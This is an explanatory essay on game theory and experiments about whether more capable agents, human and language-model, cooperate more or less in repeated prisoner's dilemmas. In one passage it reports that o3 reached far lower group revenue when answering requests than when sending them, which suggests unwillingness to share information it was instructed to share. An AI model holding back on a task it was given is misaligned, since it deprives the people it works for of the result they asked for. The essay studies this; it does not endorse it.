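# Whether greater agent capability erodes or sustains cooperation in repeated interactions

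## Repeated dilemmas and the meanings of capability

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. For example, two countries that fish the same stretch of sea each profit from a larger catch, but together they deplete the fish. Repetition changes the problem because parties who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish selfishness. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied how well this works, first with mathematical models and laboratory experiments on people, then with learning algorithms, and in the last few years with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents.

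A recent worry is that cleverer players may cooperate less. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several ways to get language models to cooperate, cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in these dilemmas. It is just as natural to expect the opposite, since it takes some intelligence to see that cooperation benefits players in the long run. Deciding between these views requires a precise game, and then a more precise idea of capability.

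### One round

The game that researchers use most is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and four numbers fix what they earn: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating with a defector. The order must be T > R > P > S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with player A's points first in each cell:

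| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player B cooperates, player A earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. People do sometimes cooperate in a single round, but the six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in one-round dilemmas, large or small, with or without explicit reasoning.

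### Many rounds

In the repeated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, and δ is the probability that another round follows the present one. With δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, and the players never know which round is the last. The same arithmetic applies to a player who cares less about later points than present ones, so δ also measures patience.

In a repeated game, players can base their moves on earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but it defects forever once the other player defects.

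Take a player who faces grim trigger. Cooperating in every round earns 3 points over an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Defecting at once earns 5, and from then on the other player defects, so the best that remains is 1 point a round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. For any payoffs, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

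Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the future looks the same from every round. The threat is credible too. Once both players defect for good, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone. Two grim triggers therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium after every possible history. Nor can a different strategy hold mutual cooperation together at a lower δ, since, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out, grim trigger carries the harshest punishment there is. (Players can take turns at exploiting each other in equilibrium from δ = 0.25, but then only half of all moves are cooperative.)

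Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, so it requires more patient players to sustain cooperation. Defecting every second round against it yields 5, 0, 5, 0, which beats a steady 3 unless δ is at least 2/3. Its threat is also less credible, because when δ is above 2/3, a player who has just suffered a defection does better by ignoring it, which restores 3 points a round, than by retaliating and starting the alternation.

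All of this assumes that the other player is certainly willing to cooperate. A real player may doubt it, and Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, built a measure of how risky cooperation is by comparing a cooperative equilibrium with the one that carries no risk, constant defection. For the simplest version, let the opponent play either grim trigger or "always defect". The expected totals are:

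| | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| Always defect | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Against a constant defector, grim trigger loses exactly 1 point, in the first round, before it learns better. Against another grim trigger it gains something that depends on δ. At δ = 0.5 the gain is zero, which is just what the equilibrium condition means: cooperating is no worse than defecting if the partner is certain to reciprocate, and worse if there is any doubt. When the two kinds of opponent are equally likely, grim trigger is the better choice only once the gain covers the 1-point loss. That happens at

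δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S), here 3/5 = 0.6.

Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when it passes this test, borrowing a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a critical value of this kind from axioms. They showed that it is strictly higher than the ordinary one and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment.

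The even odds are a convention. The probability of reciprocation needed to justify cooperating depends on δ. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner must be certain to reciprocate at δ = 0.5, but the required probability falls to one half at 0.6, one fifth at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9. When cooperation is barely an equilibrium, even slight doubt about the partner makes defection the better choice, but a modest increase in patience lets cooperation withstand much more doubt.

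Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of infinitely many strategies, and there are infinitely many equilibria too. The general result is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a two-player form of it. If the players are patient enough, a subgame perfect equilibrium can produce any outcome that the payoffs make possible and that gives each player, on average, more than the other could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible outcome in which both players average more than 1. These outcomes include full cooperation, at 3 points each, and an arrangement in which both players cooperate in odd rounds and A exploits B in even ones, for averages of about 4 for A and 1.5 for B. B accepts this arrangement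 because the alternative is mutual defection, which gives B only 1 point a round.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ. If the other player always defects, a player who cooperates loses a point each round without changing what the other does. Greater patience adds other equilibria, but neither patience nor intelligence removes this one.

### Equilibrium, arrival and play

In arguments about capability and cooperation, people often confuse three questions: whether cooperation is an equilibrium, whether players arrive at it, and whether a given agent cooperates. These questions need different evidence, and their answers can differ within a single experiment.

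Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the game, which includes what the players know. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models playing the 5, 3, 1, 0 game cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15. The models did not know how long the game would last, and conditional cooperation is equilibrium behaviour if players think the game is likely enough to continue. An early version of the manuscript, however, described a game of uncertain length with a known upper limit, although nobody had told the models about the limit. If both players know that the game cannot go past round 15, backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first) leaves constant defection as the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and the same moves look like a failure to work this out.

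Whether players come to cooperate depends on learning, and the best evidence comes from people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new randomly drawn partner for every game. They tested every combination of two values of δ (1/2 and 3/4) and three rewards for mutual cooperation. In the one treatment where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the share of students who opened a game with cooperation fell from 29% early in the session to 5.5% late in it. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the share fell from 31% to 22%. It rose only where cooperation was risk dominant, from 47% to 71%, though it fell in some of those sessions. In late games, tit-for-tat and always defect could together account for 80% of the data.

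The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and some 157,000 choices, and the pattern holds. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects opened with cooperation where it was not an equilibrium and 49% where it was. Experienced players thus seem unlikely to cooperate much unless cooperation is an equilibrium, and even then about half do not open with it. The survey's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 adds 13 percentage points to opening cooperation in people's first repeated game and 61 points by their fifteenth. A test that gives each player a single match can therefore easily miss the effect of the future altogether, which is a concern when the players are language models that start every match afresh.

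Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule, and reply optimally to those beliefs, end up in a Nash equilibrium, provided their initial beliefs don't rule out what the other is actually doing. John Nachbar later showed that this condition is hard to meet, because the strategies players can learn about and the strategies that are optimal replies may not overlap. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts the argument to language models, assuming that a model draws a guess about its opponent from its beliefs and gives a good but not necessarily perfect reply to that guess. Under conditions that exclude Nachbar's problem and some awkward games, play still eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. But by the folk theorem, that equilibrium may be full cooperation,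 constant defection or something unequal in between, so proving that capable agents converge to equilibrium does not show that they will cooperate.

What a given agent plays is a separate question. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against computer programs, starts by observing that many subjects always defect even where grim trigger is an equilibrium, and so earn less than they could. These subjects may expect others to defect, dislike risk, care in some way about the other player's earnings, or find the problem too hard. Their moves alone do not show which explanation is right, so the defection cannot simply be called a mistake.

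Researchers can ask a language model what it would do in every contingency. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and asked each of five models 50 times for its move in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They reconstructed a complete strategy for each model from the answers and checked it against the definitions. If the game never ends, all five models had partner strategies, meaning that each strategy fully cooperates with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium against itself. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, four strategies still cooperated fully with their copies, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were still equilibria.

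Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, called Forgiver, is an example of how this can happen. It defects once after being exploited and then offers cooperation again. An opponent who defects in every round against it scores 5, 1, 5, 1, for an average of 3, the same as steady cooperation. If the game has any chance of ending after each round, the opponent gets a higher expected score by always defecting, because the 5 comes first. Two copies of Forgiver always cooperate with each other, so the weakness appears only against a different strategy.

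Pal and colleagues then told the models the stopping probability and varied it from 1% to 50%. Llama played grim trigger every time, which remained an equilibrium strategy even at 50%, where δ = 0.5 is right at the threshold. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less readily as the stopping probability rose, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy. Responding sensibly to incentives and playing an equilibrium strategy are evidently separate abilities, and a model can cooperate at a high rate without either.

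### What capability means

"Capability," like "cooperation," covers several different things. At least four abilities matter in a repeated game: foresight, memory, computation, and skill at learning or predicting what the other player will do.

Foresight is the ability to take later rounds into account when choosing the present move. A player who lacks it acts as though δ were smaller than it is. Suppose the true δ is 0.9 and a player gives each further round only half the weight it deserves. That player behaves as if δ were 0.45 and defects against grim trigger, because the payoff of 5 now outweighs the heavily discounted later rounds. With full foresight, the same player would cooperate. When the players know which round is last, however, seeing further ahead can lead them to defect instead.

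Memory is the number of past rounds on which a move can depend. Without it, a player cannot reward or punish others for their past moves, so the repeated game becomes a series of single rounds. One round is enough for tit-for-tat and for a version of grim trigger that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round, which is the version GPT-4o's answers matched. One round of memory therefore makes cooperation possible as an equilibrium, and any effect of longer memory must have another cause. *The Memory Curse* (2026) isolates memory by varying the number of past rounds shown to language models from 0 to 80 as they play four dilemmas with a discount factor of 0.99. Its prisoner's dilemma payoffs are 300 for temptation, 200 for reward and 100 for punishment, so the equilibrium threshold is again 0.5. The discount factor is well above that, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium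 whenever the models see at least one past round, and beyond that point only the length of the record changes.

Computation means the work of carrying out a strategy and the usually harder work of finding a good reply to someone else's. Theorists often measure the work of carrying out a strategy by writing it as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and counting the states. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two.

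Kang distinguishes skill at prediction from foresight. An agent that predicts only the opponent's next move and plays the best reply to it will settle into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, however accurate its forecasts become. To sustain cooperation, the agent must infer the opponent's whole strategy and compare plans that run over many rounds. Simulations with a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, supported this. Even then, prediction does not always favor cooperation. A player who discovers that the opponent uses grim trigger should cooperate whenever δ is at least 0.5, but one who finds that the opponent cooperates unconditionally should defect at any δ and collect 5 points a round.

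Most measures of AI systems mix these abilities. A larger model, or one that writes out its reasoning before it answers, may improve in all four at once, and general ratings also reflect other abilities. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) illustrates how poorly such a rating can predict group performance. In its task, ten copies of one model hold different pieces of information and are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The sender loses nothing by passing a piece on, so the task is not a prisoner's dilemma. Across eight models, the correlation between a general capability rating and group performance was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

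The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When requests for information were answered automatically, o3 reached 95% of the best result, so it could do the work. When requests were sent automatically and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Low competence does not explain that result, but unwillingness to share might. The test does not fully separate the two, since o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary play but reached only 17% of the best result when requests were automated. Still, a single score for "performance in a cooperative task" would have hidden the difference between o3's two results.

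The effect of greater capability also depends on whose capability rises. If the two short-sighted players, who behave as if δ were 0.45 when it is really 0.9, both gain full foresight, cooperation becomes an equilibrium that each can recognise. If only one gains it, that player sees that cooperating with a partner who reciprocates would be better. But the partner still defects, and the best reply to a constant defector is to defect, so the improvement achieves nothing. A one-sided improvement in other abilities may do harm, since a player who predicts better than the other is well placed to find and exploit unconditional cooperators, or to hold out for the lopsided arrangement that gives it 4 and the other player 1.5.

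Experiments differ in which players become more capable, and some do not mention this. In self-play, copies of one agent meet, so a stronger model makes every player stronger, as in the task of Yadav and colleagues. In cross-play, different agents meet, and Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible pairing of their six models. Findings from one setting may not hold in the other. The effect also depends on which ability grows and how it is used. Foresight can support cooperation in a game with no known end and undermine it in a game with one, and better prediction can help a player reciprocate or exploit. Greater capability in general can therefore raise or lower cooperation. Answering the question requires specifying which ability grows, in which players, and whether the claim is about which outcomes are stable, which outcomes players reach, or how players act.

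## Foresight and games with a known end

Giving later rounds their due weight supports cooperation, while seeing the last round and working out what it implies for earlier rounds undermines cooperation. Both are kinds of foresight, and an agent that gets better at planning will probably get better at both.

### Backward induction

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Nothing follows round 10, so it is an ordinary one-round dilemma and both defect. Since both will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, cooperating in round 9 can't earn a later reward or avoid a later punishment, so both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is defection in every round, which gives each player 10 points, while steady cooperation would have given each 30.

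Allowing empty threats does not sustain cooperation. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that no Nash equilibrium can have a last round in which someone might cooperate, because that player would gain by defecting in that round and lose nothing afterwards.

The argument requires stronger assumptions about the players with each step back from the last round. To defect in round 10, player A only has to want points. To defect in round 9, A must also believe that B is rational enough to defect in round 10. To defect in round 8, A must believe that B believes that A is rational, and by round 1 the chain is nine beliefs long. Theorists usually assume common knowledge of both rationality and the length of the game, which extends the chain indefinitely. The players must also care only about their own points, care about every point, and keep the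 same preferences for all ten rounds. These premises must hold even after a player sees the other cooperate in round 1, which is evidence that one of them is false.

Backward induction also works like a race to defect first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a threshold strategy as one that plays grim trigger up to a chosen round and defects from then on. The best reply to a player who will start defecting in some round is to start one round earlier. These are A's totals near the end of the ten-round game, if B begins as a grim trigger player:

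| A's plan | B would cooperate to the end | B will defect in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate to the end | 30 | 27 |
| Defect in round 10 | 32 | 28 |
| Defect from round 9 | 30 | 30 |

In both columns, defecting in round 10 is better than cooperating to the end. Defecting from round 9 is worthwhile only if B is more likely than not to defect in round 10.

### Loosening the premises

One premise is that players care about every point. Two grim trigger players who cooperate for all ten rounds get 30 each, and the best either could do instead is 32. A player who is satisfied with coming within 2 points of the best has no reason to defect. In 1986 the economist Roy Radner made this into a solution concept, the epsilon-equilibrium, in which players are content to get close to the maximum. The gap is 2 points however long the game is, so the player gives up 0.2 points a round over ten rounds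 and 0.02 over a hundred. In round 10, however, the choice is between 5 points and 3, so to keep cooperating the player has to judge the loss against the whole game.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) reaches cooperation through a different restriction. Each player picks a single probability of following grim trigger and applies it at every point in the game, so nobody can be reliable for nine rounds and treacherous in the tenth. A slight tendency to stray is then about as likely to show in round 1 as in round 10. Straying gains T − R once and costs R − P in every remaining round, of which there are (H − 1)/2 on average in a game of H rounds. Full grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

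(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With the usual payoffs, three rounds are enough to sustain cooperation. However, a capable player can treat the last round differently from the others, and that foresight is the ability in question. The result therefore fits an agent with a settled disposition better than one that recalculates every round.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, dropped the assumption that players are certain about each other. Suppose B is selfish, but A thinks there is a small chance that B is a reciprocator who always plays tit-for-tat. If B defects in round 1, A learns that B is selfish, both defect from then on by backward induction, and B ends up with 5 + 9 = 14 points. If B acts like a reciprocator, A may keep cooperating, and B collects 3 points a round. This gives B a good reason to keep pretending, and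 because A understands this, A can cooperate even while thinking that B is probably selfish. B gains less from pretending near the end, when few rounds remain. Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, summarizes the result as showing that if one player may be committed to tit-for-tat, both cooperate until the last few rounds in any equilibrium.

The chance of meeting another grim trigger player can be small because grim trigger has much more to gain than to lose. Over ten rounds, it earns only 1 point less than always defect against a constant defector, but against another grim trigger player it earns 30 points where always defect earns 14. Grim trigger is therefore the better of the two once the chance of meeting another exceeds 1 in 17, or about 6%. The threshold is the same for an open-ended game with δ = 0.9, which also lasts ten rounds on average.

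Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that cooperation also becomes possible when the length of the game falls very slightly short of common knowledge. (His work on players who are finite automata limits their computation instead.) In the 1999 construction, the players always know the number of rounds to within one, and with a probability close to 1 they know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows, and so on, but the number of these layers is only a small fraction of the number of rounds. Each step of backward induction uses up a layer, so with five layers in a game of 100 rounds, the argument would reach only about the last five rounds. Milchtaich and Weiss note that the game must also have some chance, however tiny, of going on for any number of rounds.

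Milchtaich and Weiss's own model allows cooperation even when the length of the game is fixed and known, because the players' preferences change as they play. Each cooperative round makes them care a little less about their own points and a little more about the average of both players' points, and any defection makes them fully selfish again. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points and the average is 2.5, while if both cooperate, each gets 3 points and the average is 3. Cooperating in the last round therefore becomes worthwhile once the weight on a player's own points has fallen to one fifth. In a ten-round game, the weight has to fall by about 16% in each of the first nine rounds to reach that level. Players are more selfish in the earlier rounds, but defecting then would lose them the gains from later cooperation, and Milchtaich and Weiss prove that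 under these conditions cooperation holds from the first round to the last.

Greater capability would affect these ways of avoiding backward induction differently. A player who optimises more exactly will not give up 2 points, so Radner's kind of tolerance should shrink as skill grows. The players in the models of Kreps and colleagues and of Neyman are already fully rational, and they cooperate because of what they do not know about each other or about the length of the game. Making them more capable changes nothing unless it also makes them better informed. Milchtaich and Weiss relax the assumption about what the players want, and an agent's ability to plan is weak evidence of what it wants.

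### Short-sighted players

Players might also cooperate because they cannot look far ahead. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), each player forecasts the moves in a limited number of coming rounds and chooses the present move based on that forecast. How the player values what comes next depends partly on a "state of mind" that varies at random. In a limited forecast equilibrium, these short forecasts are correct after every possible history. Jehiel shows that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, limited foresight sometimes produces constant cooperation and can never produce constant defection. Heller describes the result more strongly, saying that in every equilibrium players cooperate in all but the first few rounds.

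This contrasts with the folk theorem, under which constant defection remains an equilibrium for players with unlimited foresight, however patient they are. Jehiel's game has no last round, though, so overlooking the end cannot explain why his players cooperate.

Jehiel assumes that players have short foresight. Heller asks whether short foresight could survive against longer foresight when looking further ahead reduces a player's payoff little or not at all. In his model, the game lasts a long and uncertain number of rounds, and a player with foresight k learns its length when k rounds remain. Each player has a probability p of finding out the other's foresight. Types that earn more points become more common. Each player gets A points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating.

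One stable population consists of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead. Before they can foresee the end of the game, they all cooperate unless they and their opponent made different moves in the previous round. They all defect in the last round. The three-step players also defect in the second-to-last round, and in the third-to-last round if they have recognised their opponent as a three-step player.

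Heller's payoffs show how the one-step players survive. With A = 5, p = 1/2 and no payoff deducted for foresight, a one-step player gives up 1 point in every match by cooperating in the second-to-last round. But three-step opponents who recognise a one-step player cooperate for an extra round. A three-step player loses the 5 points from that round whenever the opponent recognises them, which happens half the time, and recoups 1 point half the time by recognising the opponent first, for an average net loss of 2 points. One-step players therefore earn 1 point more than three-step players do against a three-step opponent, and 1 point less against a one-step opponent, so the two types earn the same when each makes up half of the population.

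If players can hardly ever recognise each other's foresight, this advantage disappears. If they nearly always can, foresight keeps lengthening and defection comes earlier, and Heller finds no stable population that cooperates early on. When the chance of recognition is between these extremes and A is above 3, the mixture of one-step and three-step players is the only stable population that cooperates early on. Other stable populations exist, but those that do not begin with cooperation become unstable as the expected length of the game grows.

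*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) finds a similar mixture in the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the stakes grow. Players who aim for their own highest payoff without considering the other's decision can coexist with players who reason one step ahead but tend to expect the game to last.

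### How people learn about the end

People playing a game with a known end usually cooperate for a while. Heller reports that in a ten-round experiment Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, pairs mostly cooperated for six rounds and began to defect in the last four. Selten and Stoecker found that cooperation broke down earlier as people gained experience, whereas James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came later.

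To resolve the contradiction, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data of five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one. In the new experiment, New York University undergraduates played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a defector earned 63 against a cooperator, who got 22. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. The second column below gives the probability of meeting a grim trigger player at which grim trigger does as well as always defect, and the others give the share of students who cooperated in the first round.

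| Version | Required probability | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The important comparison is between the middle two rows, the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, because the required probability is the same in both. Their initial cooperation rates did not differ significantly. If people cooperated more in longer games because it is harder to reason back through more rounds, as researchers had often supposed, the eight-round game should have begun with more cooperation. A longer game seems to help mainly by making cooperation more valuable, which involves the first kind of foresight, and much less by making it harder to reason back from the end.

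The students did learn to defect near the end. In the later games, only 3% to 4% of last-round moves were cooperative in any version. In the easy eight-round game, when both players cooperated in round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Average cooperation rates conceal this shift because another kind of learning works against it. Beginners switched between cooperation and defection, but with practice they settled into threshold strategies. The share of play that fit such a strategy rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. With fewer early lapses, players cooperated more in the opening rounds, even as the threshold moved earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the overall cooperation rate rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth.

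Thirty games are too few to show the long-run outcome, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four versions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, although it was still slowly falling. When the researchers gave the simulated players from that version the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Payoffs thus explain more of the difference in cooperation between versions than how people learn does. In the easy version, cooperating for a round or two too long reduced the students' payoffs very little, so they had little to learn from. This fits Radner's idea of players who are content with nearly the best payoff.

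In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar found the same slow decline in simulated evolution. Defectors eventually exploit and eliminate cooperation, but before that a population can appear stable for a long time, with partial cooperation. He also traced the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's simulation to its limited set of strategies. That version of the game had infinitely many equilibria in which the players always cooperated and none in which they always defected.

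### Five language models

Pal and colleagues tested both kinds of foresight in the same language models. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 in each situation, both when the prompt mentioned "several rounds" and in a separate one-round game.

| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection | One-round game |
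|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | 50 |

All five models almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them never did after being exploited. Unlike the others, Llama cooperated every time even when there were no future rounds (last column), so its cooperation in longer games cannot be attributed to foresight.

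A model that weighs the future should become less cooperative as the game becomes more likely to stop. When the stated stopping probability rose from 1% to 50%, GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, but it became less willing to repair a breakdown. After exploiting the other player, it returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 at the lowest probability and 9 times at the highest. Gemini opened with cooperation 49 times out of 50 at the lowest probability but less often at the highest, where one of the paper's tables gives 10 times and another implies 23. Claude's answers did not change. GPT-4o's changed without a clear direction, and its strategy was an equilibrium at every probability except 50%. GPT-4o did not defect in every round, although Pal and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues had found GPT-4 doing so once it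 knew of any stopping probability, however small.

The researchers also raised the cost of cooperating in steps, from zero to the point where mutual defection paid as much as mutual cooperation. GPT-5 and Gemini again became less cooperative. Claude kept the same strategy at every cost except the highest, where it switched to tit-for-tat.

To test the effect of a known end, the models played one game for each of the 15 pairings, which included pairings with copies of themselves. When the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it gave the length as "10 rounds", four models still cooperated throughout, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. It therefore scored 32 points to the other model's 27, except against its copy, where both scored 28.

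The four models that cooperated in round 10 passed up 2 points, since defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does. Claude and GPT-4o could clearly recognise this kind of situation, because neither cooperated in any of 50 one-round games. Either they failed to treat the tenth round as a game with no future, or nine rounds of cooperation changed what they were aiming for, much as in the model of Milchtaich and Weiss. The prompt leaves both possibilities open, because it stated that the final reward was the total number of points but did not tell the models to maximise that total.

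When the prompt added "Maximize your own number of points" and the game had no known end, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never opened with cooperation, while GPT-5 and Llama still did every time. Maximising points over several rounds is no reason to defect at once, so the first three models responded as if later rounds did not matter. Of the five models, only GPT-5 both cooperated when there were future rounds, even under this instruction, and defected when there were none. This may be because it ran at high reasoning effort.

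The wording of instructions matters a great deal. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that small open models trained to reason put too much weight on immediate payoffs. A brief reminder to optimise the total payoff across rounds made several of these models more willing to reciprocate. They could evidently take the future into account but often did not unless prompted.

### Does last-round defection spread?

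Backward induction implies that an agent that defects in round 10 and expects the same of others should also defect in round 9, and then in round 8. Pal and colleagues conclude that none of their models applied backward induction, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Defecting earlier would have lowered its score. Starting in round 9 would have earned 30 points against each of its five opponents, while defecting only in round 10 earned an average of 31.2, with 32 against four of them and 28 against its copy. GPT-5 did not know whom it was playing, but its strategy was the best reply to that group.

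Last-round defection therefore need not spread to earlier rounds while most other players cooperate to the end. It is likely to spread once more than half of them defect in the last round, because defecting from round 9 is then the better choice. After that, defecting one round earlier each time gains 2 points for the player who does it first, but leaves both players 2 points worse off once both do it. A model that defects in the last round, and knows it plays mainly against copies of itself, would already expect most of its opponents to defect in that round.

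Later tests have used more models and longer games, such as the 20-round games in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026). Endgame behaviour varies widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that in ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in the last round, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated there about 57% of the time, and GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation lasted through round 9, so its last-round defection had not spread to earlier rounds. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection matches the backward-induction outcome, but an agent that ignored the future altogether would also defect in every round.

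Weaker models may react to the description of a game without working out what it implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters play a ten-round public goods game, in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so an individual always does better by keeping it. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt told them it was the last. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them over the rounds, whereas human contributions fall in such games.

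Students in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues needed dozens of matches to start defecting a round or two earlier. A language model that starts each match afresh cannot learn this way. To start defecting earlier, it would have to reason back from the last round within a single match, remember previous matches, or be trained on games of this kind.

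## Memory of past rounds

A player who remembers previous matches can learn how the game tends to go. Memory of earlier rounds in the current match has a more basic purpose, because, as *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022) points out, a player without it can only act unconditionally.

If nobody makes mistakes, one remembered round is enough. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and looking further back would tell them nothing new.

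People press the wrong button, messages get lost, and a language model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes make an unusual move. A player who remembers more rounds may be able to tell such an accident from exploitation, but will also remember the accident for longer.

### Recovering from a mistake

Suppose two players have been cooperating with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and player A defects by accident. The table gives their points in that round and the next three, with A's points first, if both use the same strategy:

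| Round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mistake | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Next round | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Two rounds later | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Three rounds later | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake ends the cycle, and it is as likely to produce mutual defection as mutual cooperation. In a long enough game, the players cooperate in only half of their moves and average 2.25 points, even if mistakes are very rare. Two grim trigger players do worse, since they keep defecting after the first mistake.

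Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If both players use it and A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Over the two disrupted rounds, A earns 6 points and B earns 1, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 6.

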